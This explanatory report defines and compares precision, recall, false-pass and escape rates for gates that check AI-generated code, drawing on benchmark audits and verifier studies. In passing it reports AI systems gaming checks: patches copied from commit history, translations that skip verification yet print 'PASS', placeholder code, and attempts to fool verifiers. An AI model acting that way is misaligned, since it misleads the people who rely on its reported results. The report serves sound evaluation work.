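# Precision, recall and false-pass rate of verification gates for AI-generated code

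## What a verification gate decides

A verification gate is a procedure that decides whether code written by an AI system, called the generator, may go into use. Each unit the generator submits is called an artifact, which may be a function, a patch to an existing program, or a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase). The gate examines the artifact and returns one of three verdicts: pass, reject, or abstain.

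A gate is of little use unless it is separate from the generator. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that in the most widely used frameworks for AI agents, a step ends when the agent's output reports that it has finished, so everything afterwards depends on the generator's account of its own work. Under the paper's definition, a gate must read the files and never the generator's transcript, and the generator must have no permission to change the gate's code. A validation step in the same repository as the generated code often fails the second condition, because a single commit can change both the code and the check.

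Judging a gate means measuring rates, because a language model can write different programs from the same prompt. The model writes code one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that at any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can differ by one renamed variable or use entirely different algorithms.

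Some of these differences affect whether the code works. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub that uses automated tests to check whether a patch solves the issue. An agent with the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so results were mixed on roughly 37% of the tasks. A stronger model, Devstral-2, was more consistent, solving 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, but its results were still mixed on about 27%. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable, because floating-point arithmetic and the batching of requests also introduce small differences. These are open-weight models, and better ones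 may well be more consistent. *The Illusion of Safety*, a 2026 comparison of security flaws in AI and human C++ code, collected three generations per task because one may misrepresent a model.

If a gate passes a correct patch, that is almost no evidence that it will catch a bug in the next patch for the same request. A team can measure how often the gate is right over many artifacts, but it has to count correct and defective ones separately, because a gate that passes everything makes no mistakes on correct code. If the gate is itself a language model, its verdict on a single artifact can also change from run to run.

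### Kinds of gate

A test suite runs the artifact on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but it does not check other inputs. In SWE-bench Verified, at least one test must fail before the patch and pass after it, and any further tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. A suite can also reject correct code by requiring more than the task did. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that test suites written by language models accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions. In *Veritas* (2026), most of the AI agents asked to write verifiers for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, produced verifiers that rejected or gave no verdict on more than half of the reference solutions.

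A static analyser examines source code without running it and flags patterns that tend to cause problems. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran patches from three language models through the Clang static analyser and then through each project's own tests, using 212 small changes to eight open-source C projects. In code that compiled, the analyser found 9–18 null pointer dereferences (attempts to use a memory address that points to nothing) and 9–72 unsafe type conversions, depending on the model. The tests instead caught partial fixes, empty patches and fixes to the wrong thing. The analyser would miss an empty patch because the patch adds no faulty code and the analyser has no rule for what the change was supposed to achieve.

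An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and gives a verdict, and its instructions largely determine what it examines. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system where coding agents and their evaluators evolve together, prints some of these instructions. One reviewer had to infer the intended behaviour, check whether the code implemented it, look for regressions and syntax or type errors, and only then consider style. An earlier reviewer's instructions included "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass", which makes passing the default for borderline patches. Other AI reviewers do more than read the change. The judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) writes a small program to generate inputs on which the candidate should fail. Training it for this search raised the share of its accepted programs that were correct from 59.18% to 83.37% on the harder of its test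 sets.

A proof checker decides whether code satisfies a formal specification. In languages such as Dafny, as *DafnyCert* (2026) describes, the developer states what must hold before and after a method runs, and an automated solver checks the implementation against both statements. A successful proof covers every input that the specification allows, which no test suite can match, but it does not detect mistakes in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, where one routine encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. Every proof succeeded, and only test vectors for the larger sets exposed the error. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) notes that evaluations of such pipelines typically report only the share of samples that the checker accepted. That share includes correct proofs of wrong specifications.

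### Ground truth

Measuring how often a gate is right requires knowing which artifacts are correct. This knowledge is called the ground truth, and it must come from a standard independent of the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damage correct artifacts, so the kind of edit determines each label before any gate runs. They also show that when the gate is a test suite, if testers assume that every planted defect the gate missed was a harmless edit and discard it, the measured false-pass rate falls to zero however bad the suite is. A collection of artifacts with trustworthy labels is called a golden suite.

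The harder problem is that "correct" has several reasonable meanings, and a gate's error rates depend on which one the tester picks.

One meaning of "correct" is that the code passes a stronger test suite than the gate's own. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took patches from three tools that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers had changed for the original fix. When they ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then generated tests to compare each patch with the human-written one, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently, though a difference in behaviour need not be an error. They inspected a sample of these divergent patches by hand, judged 28.6% of the sample certainly incorrect, and extrapolated to an error rate of about 11% among all the patches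 that had passed.

In one of their cases, a wrong patch passed the tests. When automatic evaluation was off, the mathematics library SymPy rejected a point with coordinates 1 and 2 because it wrongly classified them as imaginary. The human fix corrected how SymPy detects imaginary numbers, while the AI patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The AI patch removed the false error, but it also made SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

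Stronger tests catch more of the wrong patches that pass existing suites. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests to exercise code that the existing suites missed and to catch plausible wrong patches. Their suites rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

"Correct" can also mean that the code meets a written specification, including parts that ordinary tests don't check. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected requirements that maintainers had raised in real code reviews, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code, and built 303 repair tasks around them. Agents produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34%) broke the stated requirement. The failure rate can be higher when the specification governs how the code computes its result.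 *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited six validators for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. A task may require a newly written matrix multiplication, for example, and a candidate that calls a library routine instead returns the right numbers but breaks the rule. Of the candidates that each validator accepted and that the audit could label, 51.7–66.9% failed the audit. The researchers had constructed some of the candidates as controls, so these figures describe only the audit's collection.

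The third meaning is that a maintainer would accept the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI pull requests. They would have declined to merge roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Some objections were about broken behaviour and others about style or the project's conventions, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing their origin, and accepted only 68%. If these noisy decisions were treated as ground truth, a gate that passed all 47 would appear to have let through about fifteen defective patches.

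These studies used different agents and tasks, so the spread from 7.8% to about half is not a clean measure of how much the standard matters. I would still be wrong to treat it as mostly noise, 

since Wang and colleagues got both 7.8% and about 11% from one set of patches by changing only the standard. No single standard suits everyone. A team worried about crashes in production has little reason to count clumsy naming as a defect, while a team that must maintain the code for ten years may want to.

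The labels can also be wrong. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 benchmark tasks that a review had flagged. They quarantined 73 because of faults in the tests or the surrounding machinery, most often insufficient tests. A disagreement between a gate and a benchmark can therefore be the benchmark's error. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) scored a security verifier only on inputs with known labels, because a disagreement with the benchmark could mean either that the verifier was wrong or that the benchmark had missed a vulnerability.

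### A gate with 1,000 artifacts

An invented example makes the counting concrete. A generator submits 1,000 artifacts, and by some fixed standard 800 are correct and 200 are defective. The gate returns these verdicts:

| Verdict | Correct | Defective | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Reject | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Abstain | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The columns depend on the ground truth and the rows on the gate. If a stricter standard reclassified 70 of the 720 correct passes as defective, the top row would read 650 and 80, even though the gate's decisions were the same.

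With a pass as the positive result, recall and the false-reject rate come from the column of correct artifacts, the false-pass rate from the column of defective artifacts, and precision from the row of passes. The escape rate is the share of all 1,000 artifacts that were defective and passed. The abstention rate and the defect share also use all 1,000 artifacts as the denominator, and the defect share is the proportion that were defective before the gate acted.

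## False-pass rate and recall: how a gate treats defective and correct code

The false-pass rate is the share of defective artifacts that a gate passes. In the example above, the gate passed 10 of the 200 defective artifacts, so the rate is 5%. Recall is the share of correct artifacts that the gate passes, here 720 of 800, or 90%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct artifacts that it rejects, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Recall and the false-reject rate add up to 95% in this example because the gate abstained on the remaining 40 correct artifacts. They add up to 100% for a gate that never abstains.

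Each rate uses only one column of the table, so a change in the mix of correct and defective code doesn't by itself change any of them. If the generator got worse and submitted 400 defective artifacts of the same kinds, the gate would pass about 20, and its false-pass rate would still be 5%.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give a simple model of why the condition "of the same kinds" matters so much. Suppose a defective program misbehaves on a fraction ε of its possible inputs, and a test suite tries k inputs drawn at random. The program passes the whole suite with probability (1 − ε)^k. With 1,000 tests, a bug that affects one input in a hundred almost never gets through (probability about 0.00004), but a bug that affects one input in 10,000 gets through about 90% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take roughly 30,000 tests. Real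 test writers choose inputs where they expect bugs rather than at random, which helps with the bugs they foresee. Still, the same suite can have a false-pass rate near zero on one collection of defects and near 90% on another, so the figure means little without a description of the defects.

### Reading the two rates together

A gate that rejects everything has a recall and a false-pass rate of 0%, and one that passes everything has 100% for both. A gate that ignores the code and passes 60% of artifacts at random has about 60% for both. So neither rate alone shows that a gate can tell correct code from defective code. A recall higher than the false-pass rate is evidence that it can, and in the example the difference is 85 points.

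Some gates have a dial that moves both rates at once. An AI reviewer might give each artifact a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be correct, and the gate might pass everything at or above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff can only add passes, so recall and the false-pass rate both rise or stay where they are. Here is an invented reviewer on the same 1,000 artifacts, with no abstentions:

| Cutoff | Correct passed (of 800) | Defective passed (of 200) | Recall | False-pass rate |
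|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 776 | 60 | 97% | 30% |
| 80 | 720 | 10 | 90% | 5% |
| 95 | 480 | 2 | 60% | 1% |

The reviewer is equally good at judging code in every row. Moving the cutoff from 80 to 50 lets through 56 more correct artifacts and 50 more defective ones, which looks like a very bad tradeoff for most teams. Moving it from 80 to 95 blocks eight more defective artifacts and 240 more correct ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an escaped defect does.

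A test suite has no cutoff, but adding a test has a similar effect. Code must pass every test, so an extra test can only turn passes into rejections. If the test checks something the task requires, only defective code fails it, and the false-pass rate falls without reducing recall. If the test's expected output is wrong, correct code fails too, and recall falls. A team can therefore improve one rate without worsening the other, but only by improving the checks themselves.

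### Two meanings of "precision first"

So far a pass has been the positive result. Many people who work on bug-finding tools count a flagged defect as the positive result instead, which is natural when the tool's output is a list of alarms. The same words then refer to different quantities:

| Quantity | Name if a pass is positive | Name if a flagged defect is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct artifacts that pass | Recall | Specificity |
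| Share of defective artifacts that pass | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| Share of correct artifacts rejected | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
| Share of defective artifacts rejected | Specificity | Recall |
| Share of passes that are correct | Precision | Negative predictive value |
| Share of rejections that are defective | Negative predictive value | Precision |

(The false-positive and false-negative rates swap exactly, as the table has them, only if the gate always decides or if abstentions have their own category.)

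In the example, the gate's recall depends on which outcomes count as positive. It is 90% if a pass is positive, 80% (160 of 200) if a rejection is positive, and 95% if rejections and abstentions are both positive.

The confusion is most dangerous in an instruction such as "precision first", because two teams could agree on it and build opposite gates. If a flagged defect is the positive result, high precision means that most alarms are right. The easy way to achieve this is to raise an alarm only when the evidence is overwhelming. That policy favours throughput, since developers get few spurious interruptions and most code goes through, including code with less obvious defects. If a pass is the positive result, high precision means that most released code is correct. The easy way to achieve this is to favour safety and pass code only when there is strong evidence that it is correct.

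### Gates that language models write

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for gates that AI agents wrote. For each of 222 tasks, an agent received the instructions and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers then ran each program on solutions its agent had not seen, using 1,566 correct and 3,427 defective solutions across all tasks. The correct ones included reformatted copies of a reference solution and different ways of doing the task. The defective ones included partial solutions, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

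The verifiers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, passed 1,012 of the 1,566 correct solutions, rejected 545 and gave no verdict on 9, for a recall of 64.6% and a false-reject rate of 34.8%. They passed 228 of the 3,427 defective solutions, a false-pass rate of 6.7%. That rate again varied with the kind of defect, at about 5.5% for ordinary errors and 10.5% for attacks. Most of these tasks involve calling tools or changing records in an application. Only 47 are coding tasks, with 190 correct and 444 defective patches. Astra's verifiers did better on those, passing 78.3% of the correct patches and rejecting 97.5% of the defective ones, averaged over tasks.

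Averaged over all tasks, each of the 19 models compared in a common setup rejected a larger share of defective solutions than it accepted of correct ones. Recall, the share of correct solutions accepted, ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, while the share of defective solutions rejected ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%.

Much of this lean comes from gates that reject everything. In records for nine of the models, Yin and colleagues found that verifiers which returned "fail" on every solution to their task produced 87.9–96.0% of the false rejections. For Astra the share was 92.7%, or about 505 of the 545. In a separate batch of Astra verifiers under four settings, 68–75 of the 222 rejected everything, while 123–135 passed every correct solution. A recall of about 65% therefore describes hardly any individual verifier, because most either accept nearly all correct solutions or reject everything.

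These useless verifiers also make the false-pass rate misleadingly low, because a verifier that rejects everything adds defective solutions to the denominator and no false passes to the numerator. On the coding tasks, the verifiers from 17 of the 19 models passed 0.0% of the attacks. Those from one of the 17, the older model GPT-5.1, also passed none of the correct patches.

Yin and colleagues read some of the failed verifiers. For a task about a bug in the web framework Django, Astra's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The task contained no such rule, and all four correct patches changed a file with that name. The agent had tested its verifier only on a correct patch that edited a different file, and more tests of that sort would not have exposed the mistake. The researchers chose these cases because they had failed, so they show how false rejections arise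 but not how common each cause is.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* found the same split in ordinary unit tests. Each model wrote test suites for short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378), using only the problem descriptions. The suites accepted 4–44% of correct solutions. On HumanEval+, the researchers ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. The suites rejected 94–99.8% of the wrong ones, so they would look excellent if only false passes were measured.

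Most of the models that wrote the test suites were small open-weight models that made one attempt without reasoning first, so the range isn't a good guide to what current systems can do. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of correct solutions and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, reasoning raised the figure for Opus from 49% to 79%. The figure for GPT-5.1 fell from 39% to 32%, a drop small enough to be noise.

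Test suites rejected correct code mostly because their expected outputs were wrong. Of 164 suites from one mid-sized model, 115 ran properly but rejected the benchmark's own reference solution, typically because the model had chosen a sensible input but given the wrong expected output for it. For nearly every model on HumanEval+, the suites that accepted the reference solution rejected no more than about 5% of the other correct solutions. For the mid-sized model, that rate rose to about 6% when the solutions came from other model families and so differed more in style.

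I think this is the most useful finding in either study for someone who has to decide whether to trust a gate.

Running each test suite once against a solution known to be correct exposes most of the bad gates, but only 5–39% of the suites passed this check. In suites from the mid-sized model, replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output raised the usable share from 20.7% to 69.0%, and the repaired suites still rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions. Recall rose with almost no increase in false passes because the checks themselves had improved. Both the check and the repair require a correct solution, which a team with a new task usually doesn't have.

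Recall can also rise because a gate has become more lenient, so higher recall alone doesn't show that the gate has improved. When Yin and colleagues gave Astra a higher reasoning effort in one setup, its verifiers for tool-calling tasks passed 63 more of the 734 correct solutions. They also passed 128 more of the 2,214 defective ones, and rejected only three defective solutions they had passed before. By contrast, moving Claude Opus 4.8 from the common setup to Anthropic's own coding tool raised both average recall, from 67.7% to 75.8%, and the share of defective solutions rejected, from 86.3% to 90.4%.

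### Good averages and reliable gates

Gates can average high on both rates and still judge every patch correctly on very few tasks. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 619 tasks from real software projects, using 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches from coding agents. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. Agents wrote their own test suite for each task, and the researchers ran each suite on all the patches for that task.

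Besides the two separate rates, they computed a joint success rate. A task counts as a success only if the suite fails on the original buggy program, passes on the reference fix, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one. The table converts their results to this report's terms. The false-pass rates are upper bounds because they did not count runs with no usable result as rejections.

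| Model that wrote the tests | Recall | False-pass rate, at most | Joint success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 14.1% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 25.9% | 5.5% |

The best joint result, 9.2%, is 57 of 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected every incorrect patch on 47.7% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.6%, but these were mostly different tasks. If the two outcomes had been independent, both would have occurred on about 13.6% of tasks. The small overlap isn't surprising, because a suite can score perfectly on rejection by rejecting every patch, or on acceptance by accepting every patch.

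Which model ranks first depends on the summary metric. GPT-5.6-sol leads on joint success, though its lead over Claude Opus 5 is not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 leads by about 14 points on the difference between recall and the false-pass rate. The joint rate also depends on how many patches each task has, here an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect. A suite fails a task if it misjudges any one of them, so a larger collection would lower the same suite's score. Lu and colleagues also report an "F1" score that combines recall with the share of incorrect patches rejected. F1 usually combines precision and recall, so their scores aren't comparable with F1 scores elsewhere.

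The rates also varied widely between task sources. On tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's suites had a recall of 79.2% and rejected 82.6% of incorrect patches. On tasks from DeepSWE, their recall was 34.3% and they rejected 96.8% of incorrect patches. A team can't assume that either pair of rates would hold for its own codebase.

One of the tasks comes from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol's suite failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix, as it should. But it rejected a correct patch because it required an error whenever the setting was empty, a requirement that isn't in the issue. It also accepted a patch labelled incorrect because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. The issue doesn't mention order either, so accepting that patch was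 arguably right and the official tests were too strict.

### Benchmark tests that reject correct code

The official tests are also gates, and they are known to reject correct code. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described some tests in the original SWE-bench that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers reviewed the tasks, with three examining each one. Epoch AI still estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

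OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) suggests that the problem is larger. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, not counting any flawed tasks among those OpenAI didn't audit.

Two cases show how such tests reject correct code. For a task from the Python checker pylint, the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem under any other function name fails immediately. OpenAI explains that in a task from SymPy, the original change fixed three separate issues and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

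The 59.4% figure is a share of tasks, not a false-reject rate, which requires a count of correct patches. A flawed test might reject every correct patch for its task or only an unusual one. OpenAI also chose tasks that models kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to the rest of the benchmark.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Some of these tests require the exact class names from the original fix.

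Some correct patches can still pass the tests of a "broken" task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a top score of 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the top model passed must make up at least 10% of all tasks. Some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, which would get a patch past even a test that demands one particular function name.

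### Soundness, completeness and the limits of a proof

In formal verification, a checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification. Soundness therefore corresponds to a false-pass rate of 0%, measured against the specification, and completeness to a recall of 100%.

Proof checkers are designed for a low false-pass rate rather than high recall. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". A correct program doesn't pass until someone finds a proof of it, which can be hard. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 tasks of Verina, a benchmark in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The tests passed 142 of the programs. The model then had 50 attempts to prove each of these correct and 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved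 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 undecided.

A gate that passed only the proved programs would have a recall of at least 29/142, or 20%. The true figure is higher if some of the undecided programs are defective, but nobody knows how many are. On VeriBench, a second Lean benchmark, the model proved one of the 60 programs that passed the tests. GPT-5.1 did about as well, proving 35 of 136 on Verina and one of 44 on VeriBench. A larger budget would yield more proofs, and newer models may well find more too. The recall of this kind of gate depends on both the checker and the skill of whoever looks for the proof.

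Even a sound checker can pass wrong code if the specification is wrong, as with FrodoKEM. *Verified but Vacuous* divides the ways verification can fall short into three "surfaces", each with its own measurement.

Surface A is whether the checker accepts the proof. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing pipeline that writes Dafny programs. The checker accepted 1,625 of 1,640 samples (99.1%) on the HumanEval problems.

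Surface B is whether the proof is connected to a separate specification, tested by checking whether the program's postconditions (the conditions it must meet when it finishes) refer to anything that specification defines. Only 1.9% of the 1,625 accepted samples passed, and 94.7% had no postconditions. For those, Dafny had proved useful properties such as termination, but not that the answer was correct. The model was probably imitating the pipeline's example prompt, which has no postconditions either. A sample can fail this test and still be meaningfully specified, because a programmer can write a good postcondition directly into the program. It can also pass without being meaningfully specified, since the condition it names may be true of every output.

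Surface C is whether the specification captures the requirement. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero, a sound checker will accept a program that always returns 0. To see how often something like this happens, the researchers ran hidden tests on programs fully verified by their own pipeline, which enforces the surface B test. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the hidden tests could produce the same result.

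Hidden tests can miss weak specifications too, because a program may be correct even though its proof establishes very little. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed all of a stricter set of checks. One of these checks tests whether the promised conditions reject wrong outputs.

The 11.5% and 14.8% are the shares of passed programs that were defective, which is the complement of precision. They are not false-pass rates, because the denominator of a false-pass rate is all the defective programs that the pipeline produced, including those that the checker rejected.

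## Precision and escape rate: how much released code is defective

In the example, the gate passed 730 of 1,000 artifacts. Of those, 720 were correct, so its precision is 98.6%. The other 10 were defective, so its escape rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Precision is more useful to someone about to run released code, because it is the probability that the code works. The escape rate is more useful for planning, because multiplying it by the number of submissions gives the number of defective artifacts to expect in use.

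A team can calculate both from three numbers. Let p be the share of submitted artifacts that are correct, so that 1 − p is the defect share. Let r be the gate's recall and f its false-pass rate. Correct artifacts that pass then make up pr of all submissions, and defective artifacts that pass make up (1 − p)f. This gives:

escape rate = (1 − p)f

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The formula for precision is Bayes' rule. It uses how often the gate passes correct and defective code to calculate the probability that a passed artifact is correct. In the example, p is 0.8, r is 0.9 and f is 0.05, so correct passes are 0.72 of submissions and defective passes are 0.01. Precision is therefore 0.72/0.73, or about 0.986.

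The contributions of the generator and the gate are easier to see in odds. The generator produces 800 correct artifacts and 200 defective ones, so the odds that an artifact is correct are 4 to 1 before the gate acts. A pass multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 18 for this gate, raising them to 72 to 1.

### The same gate with a different generator

Suppose that recall stays at 90% and the false-pass rate at 5% while the generator changes. For 1,000 submissions, the results are:

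| Defect share | Correct passed | Defective passed | Precision | Escape rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 360 | 30 | 92.3% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 720 | 10 | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 882 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The gate is the same in every row, but its precision varies because precision also depends on the generator. A gate that passed everything from the best of these generators would have a precision of 98%, higher than the 92.3% that the good gate reaches with the worst generator. To see what a gate adds, a team has to compare its precision with the share of incoming code that was already correct.

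*Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models wrote scripts for OpenROAD, a program for designing computer chips. A verifier checked each script before it ran, and the system used the verifier's diagnosis to repair scripts that failed the check. The researchers counted a script as defective if it raised an error, crashed or took more than 120 seconds, so a script that ran smoothly but did the wrong thing counted as correct.

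Precision was 50.8% with only a simple static check and 84.9% with the full verifier. The verifier was useful for repairing scripts, raising the share that worked from 50.8% to 82.5% of 120 tasks, but it was a weak gate. Assuming that the precision and recall figures describe the same 120 tasks, the static check passed every script, including all 59 defective ones. The full verifier passed 90 of 99 working scripts and 16 of 21 defective ones, a false-pass rate of about 76%. Passing all 120 repaired and unrepaired scripts at that stage would have given a precision of 82.5%, so the verifier's final verdicts added only 2.4 points.

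Precision also depends on recall, while the escape rate doesn't. If the example gate passed only 360 correct artifacts and the same 10 defective ones, its precision would fall to 97.3%, although it would release no more defective code. A gate that passed 80 correct artifacts and one defective one would have a precision of 98.8%, slightly better than the example gate's, while rejecting 90% of the correct code. A gate that rejects everything has an escape rate of zero, but its precision is undefined because it passes nothing.

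As the generator improves, passes become more trustworthy and rejections less so. When 20% of artifacts are defective, 80% of those the example gate rejects are defective (160 of 200). If only 2% were defective, the gate would reject 16 of 20 defective artifacts and 49 of 980 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the artifacts it rejects would be defective.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same effect in tools that detect invented citations. It counts fakes as positives, so its "precision" corresponds to the share of a code gate's rejections that are defective. If 2% of citations are fake, only about 16% of the best independent verifier's flags are correct. Varying the share of fakes from 1% to 5% left the ranking of the verifiers almost unchanged, because that share is the same for every verifier and cancels when two are compared. Likewise, when two gates check code from the same generator,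 the one with the higher r/f has the higher precision.

A generator's defect share depends on when it submits its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 code-generation events introduced errors that Claude corrected before committing anything. Eight were errors in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change. A gate that checks every draft would receive these errors, but one that runs only at each commit would not.

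### When the false-pass rate changes too

The table assumes that every generator makes the same kinds of mistake. A scientific-code study shows how badly that assumption can fail.

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, used three open-weight models to translate 30 scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing parallel code. Each model worked within two systems, the researchers' own and an older one called LASSI. The gate compiled and ran each translation, and passed it if it exited normally and didn't print a failure message. It passed 700 of the 999 translations. A language model then applied a stricter rubric, which required the program to do the real computation and produce plausible numbers. The language model rejected 117 of those 700 and accepted none that the gate had rejected.

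Treating the judge's verdicts as the ground truth, the paper's counts give these rates for each combination:

| System and model | Defect share | False-pass rate | Precision | Escape rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New system, Kimi K2.7 Code | 14% | 61% | 91% | 8% |
| New system, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29% | 60% | 81% | 17% |
| New system, GLM 5.2 | 32% | 32% | 87% | 10% |
| LASSI, Kimi K2.7 Code | 51% | 17% | 85% | 9% |
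| LASSI, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54% | 36% | 71% | 19% |
| LASSI, GLM 5.2 | 72% | 9% | 81% | 7% |

LASSI with GLM 5.2 produced the most defective translations, 121, but had the lowest escape rate because the gate caught all but 11 of them. The new system with Kimi produced only 23 defective translations, but the gate passed 14 of them. One likely reason is that both systems repair code in response to the gate's checks, and the new system does so more successfully. These repairs remove defects that the gate can detect, so the defects that remain are more likely to be ones it misses.

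The most common of the 117 escapes were placeholder code (31), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). In one case of skipped verification, the translated program still printed "PASS" but no longer compared its output with the reference answer.

These labels are less reliable than labels from a trusted reference would be. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also written a third of the translations and was instructed to fail any output it couldn't verify. Some of the 117 may therefore be correct. The judge might also have passed defects that a numerical comparison would catch.

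### What "escape rate" is a share of

People use "escape rate" for at least three quantities. They all have the number of defective passes on top and differ in what they divide it by:

| Defective passes divided by | Example gate | Scientific code | Equivalent term |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All submissions | 10/1,000 = 1% | 117/999 = 11.7% | Escape rate, as defined here |
| All defective artifacts | 10/200 = 5% | 117/416 = 28.1% | False-pass rate |
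| All passes | 10/730 = 1.4% | 117/700 = 16.7% | One minus precision |

The software industry often measures escape rate as a share of all defects. DevelopSense, which teaches software testing, reports a client's definition of "defect escape rate" as defects found in the released product divided by total defects, but says it doesn't recommend the measure. The glossary of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, defines the complementary "defect detection percentage" as the number of defects found at one stage of testing, divided by that number plus any found later by other means. The Google Testing Blog suggests a similar measure, the ratio of defects found before production to all defects in the product.

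These industry measures differ from a false-pass rate because they count individual defects, so a pull request with three bugs counts three times, and because they can include only the defects that somebody has found.

Academic papers also differ in how they define the false-pass rate. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a verifier on 229 attempts by AI agents at retail tasks, not coding tasks, and reports a "false-pass rate" of 20.96%. This is an escape rate, because it is the 48 false passes divided by all 229 attempts. Only 137 of the attempts were invalid, and the verifier passed 35% of those.

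"False positive rate" causes similar confusion. When a pass counts as the positive result, the term should mean the false-pass rate, but Jayasuriya and colleagues evidently use it for one minus precision. They report a "verifier false positive rate" of 20.0% and a precision of 80.0%, which changed to 6.7% and 93.3% after they filtered out scripts with high uncertainty scores. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, and the paper describes the 20.0% as programs "marked as valid" that still fail.

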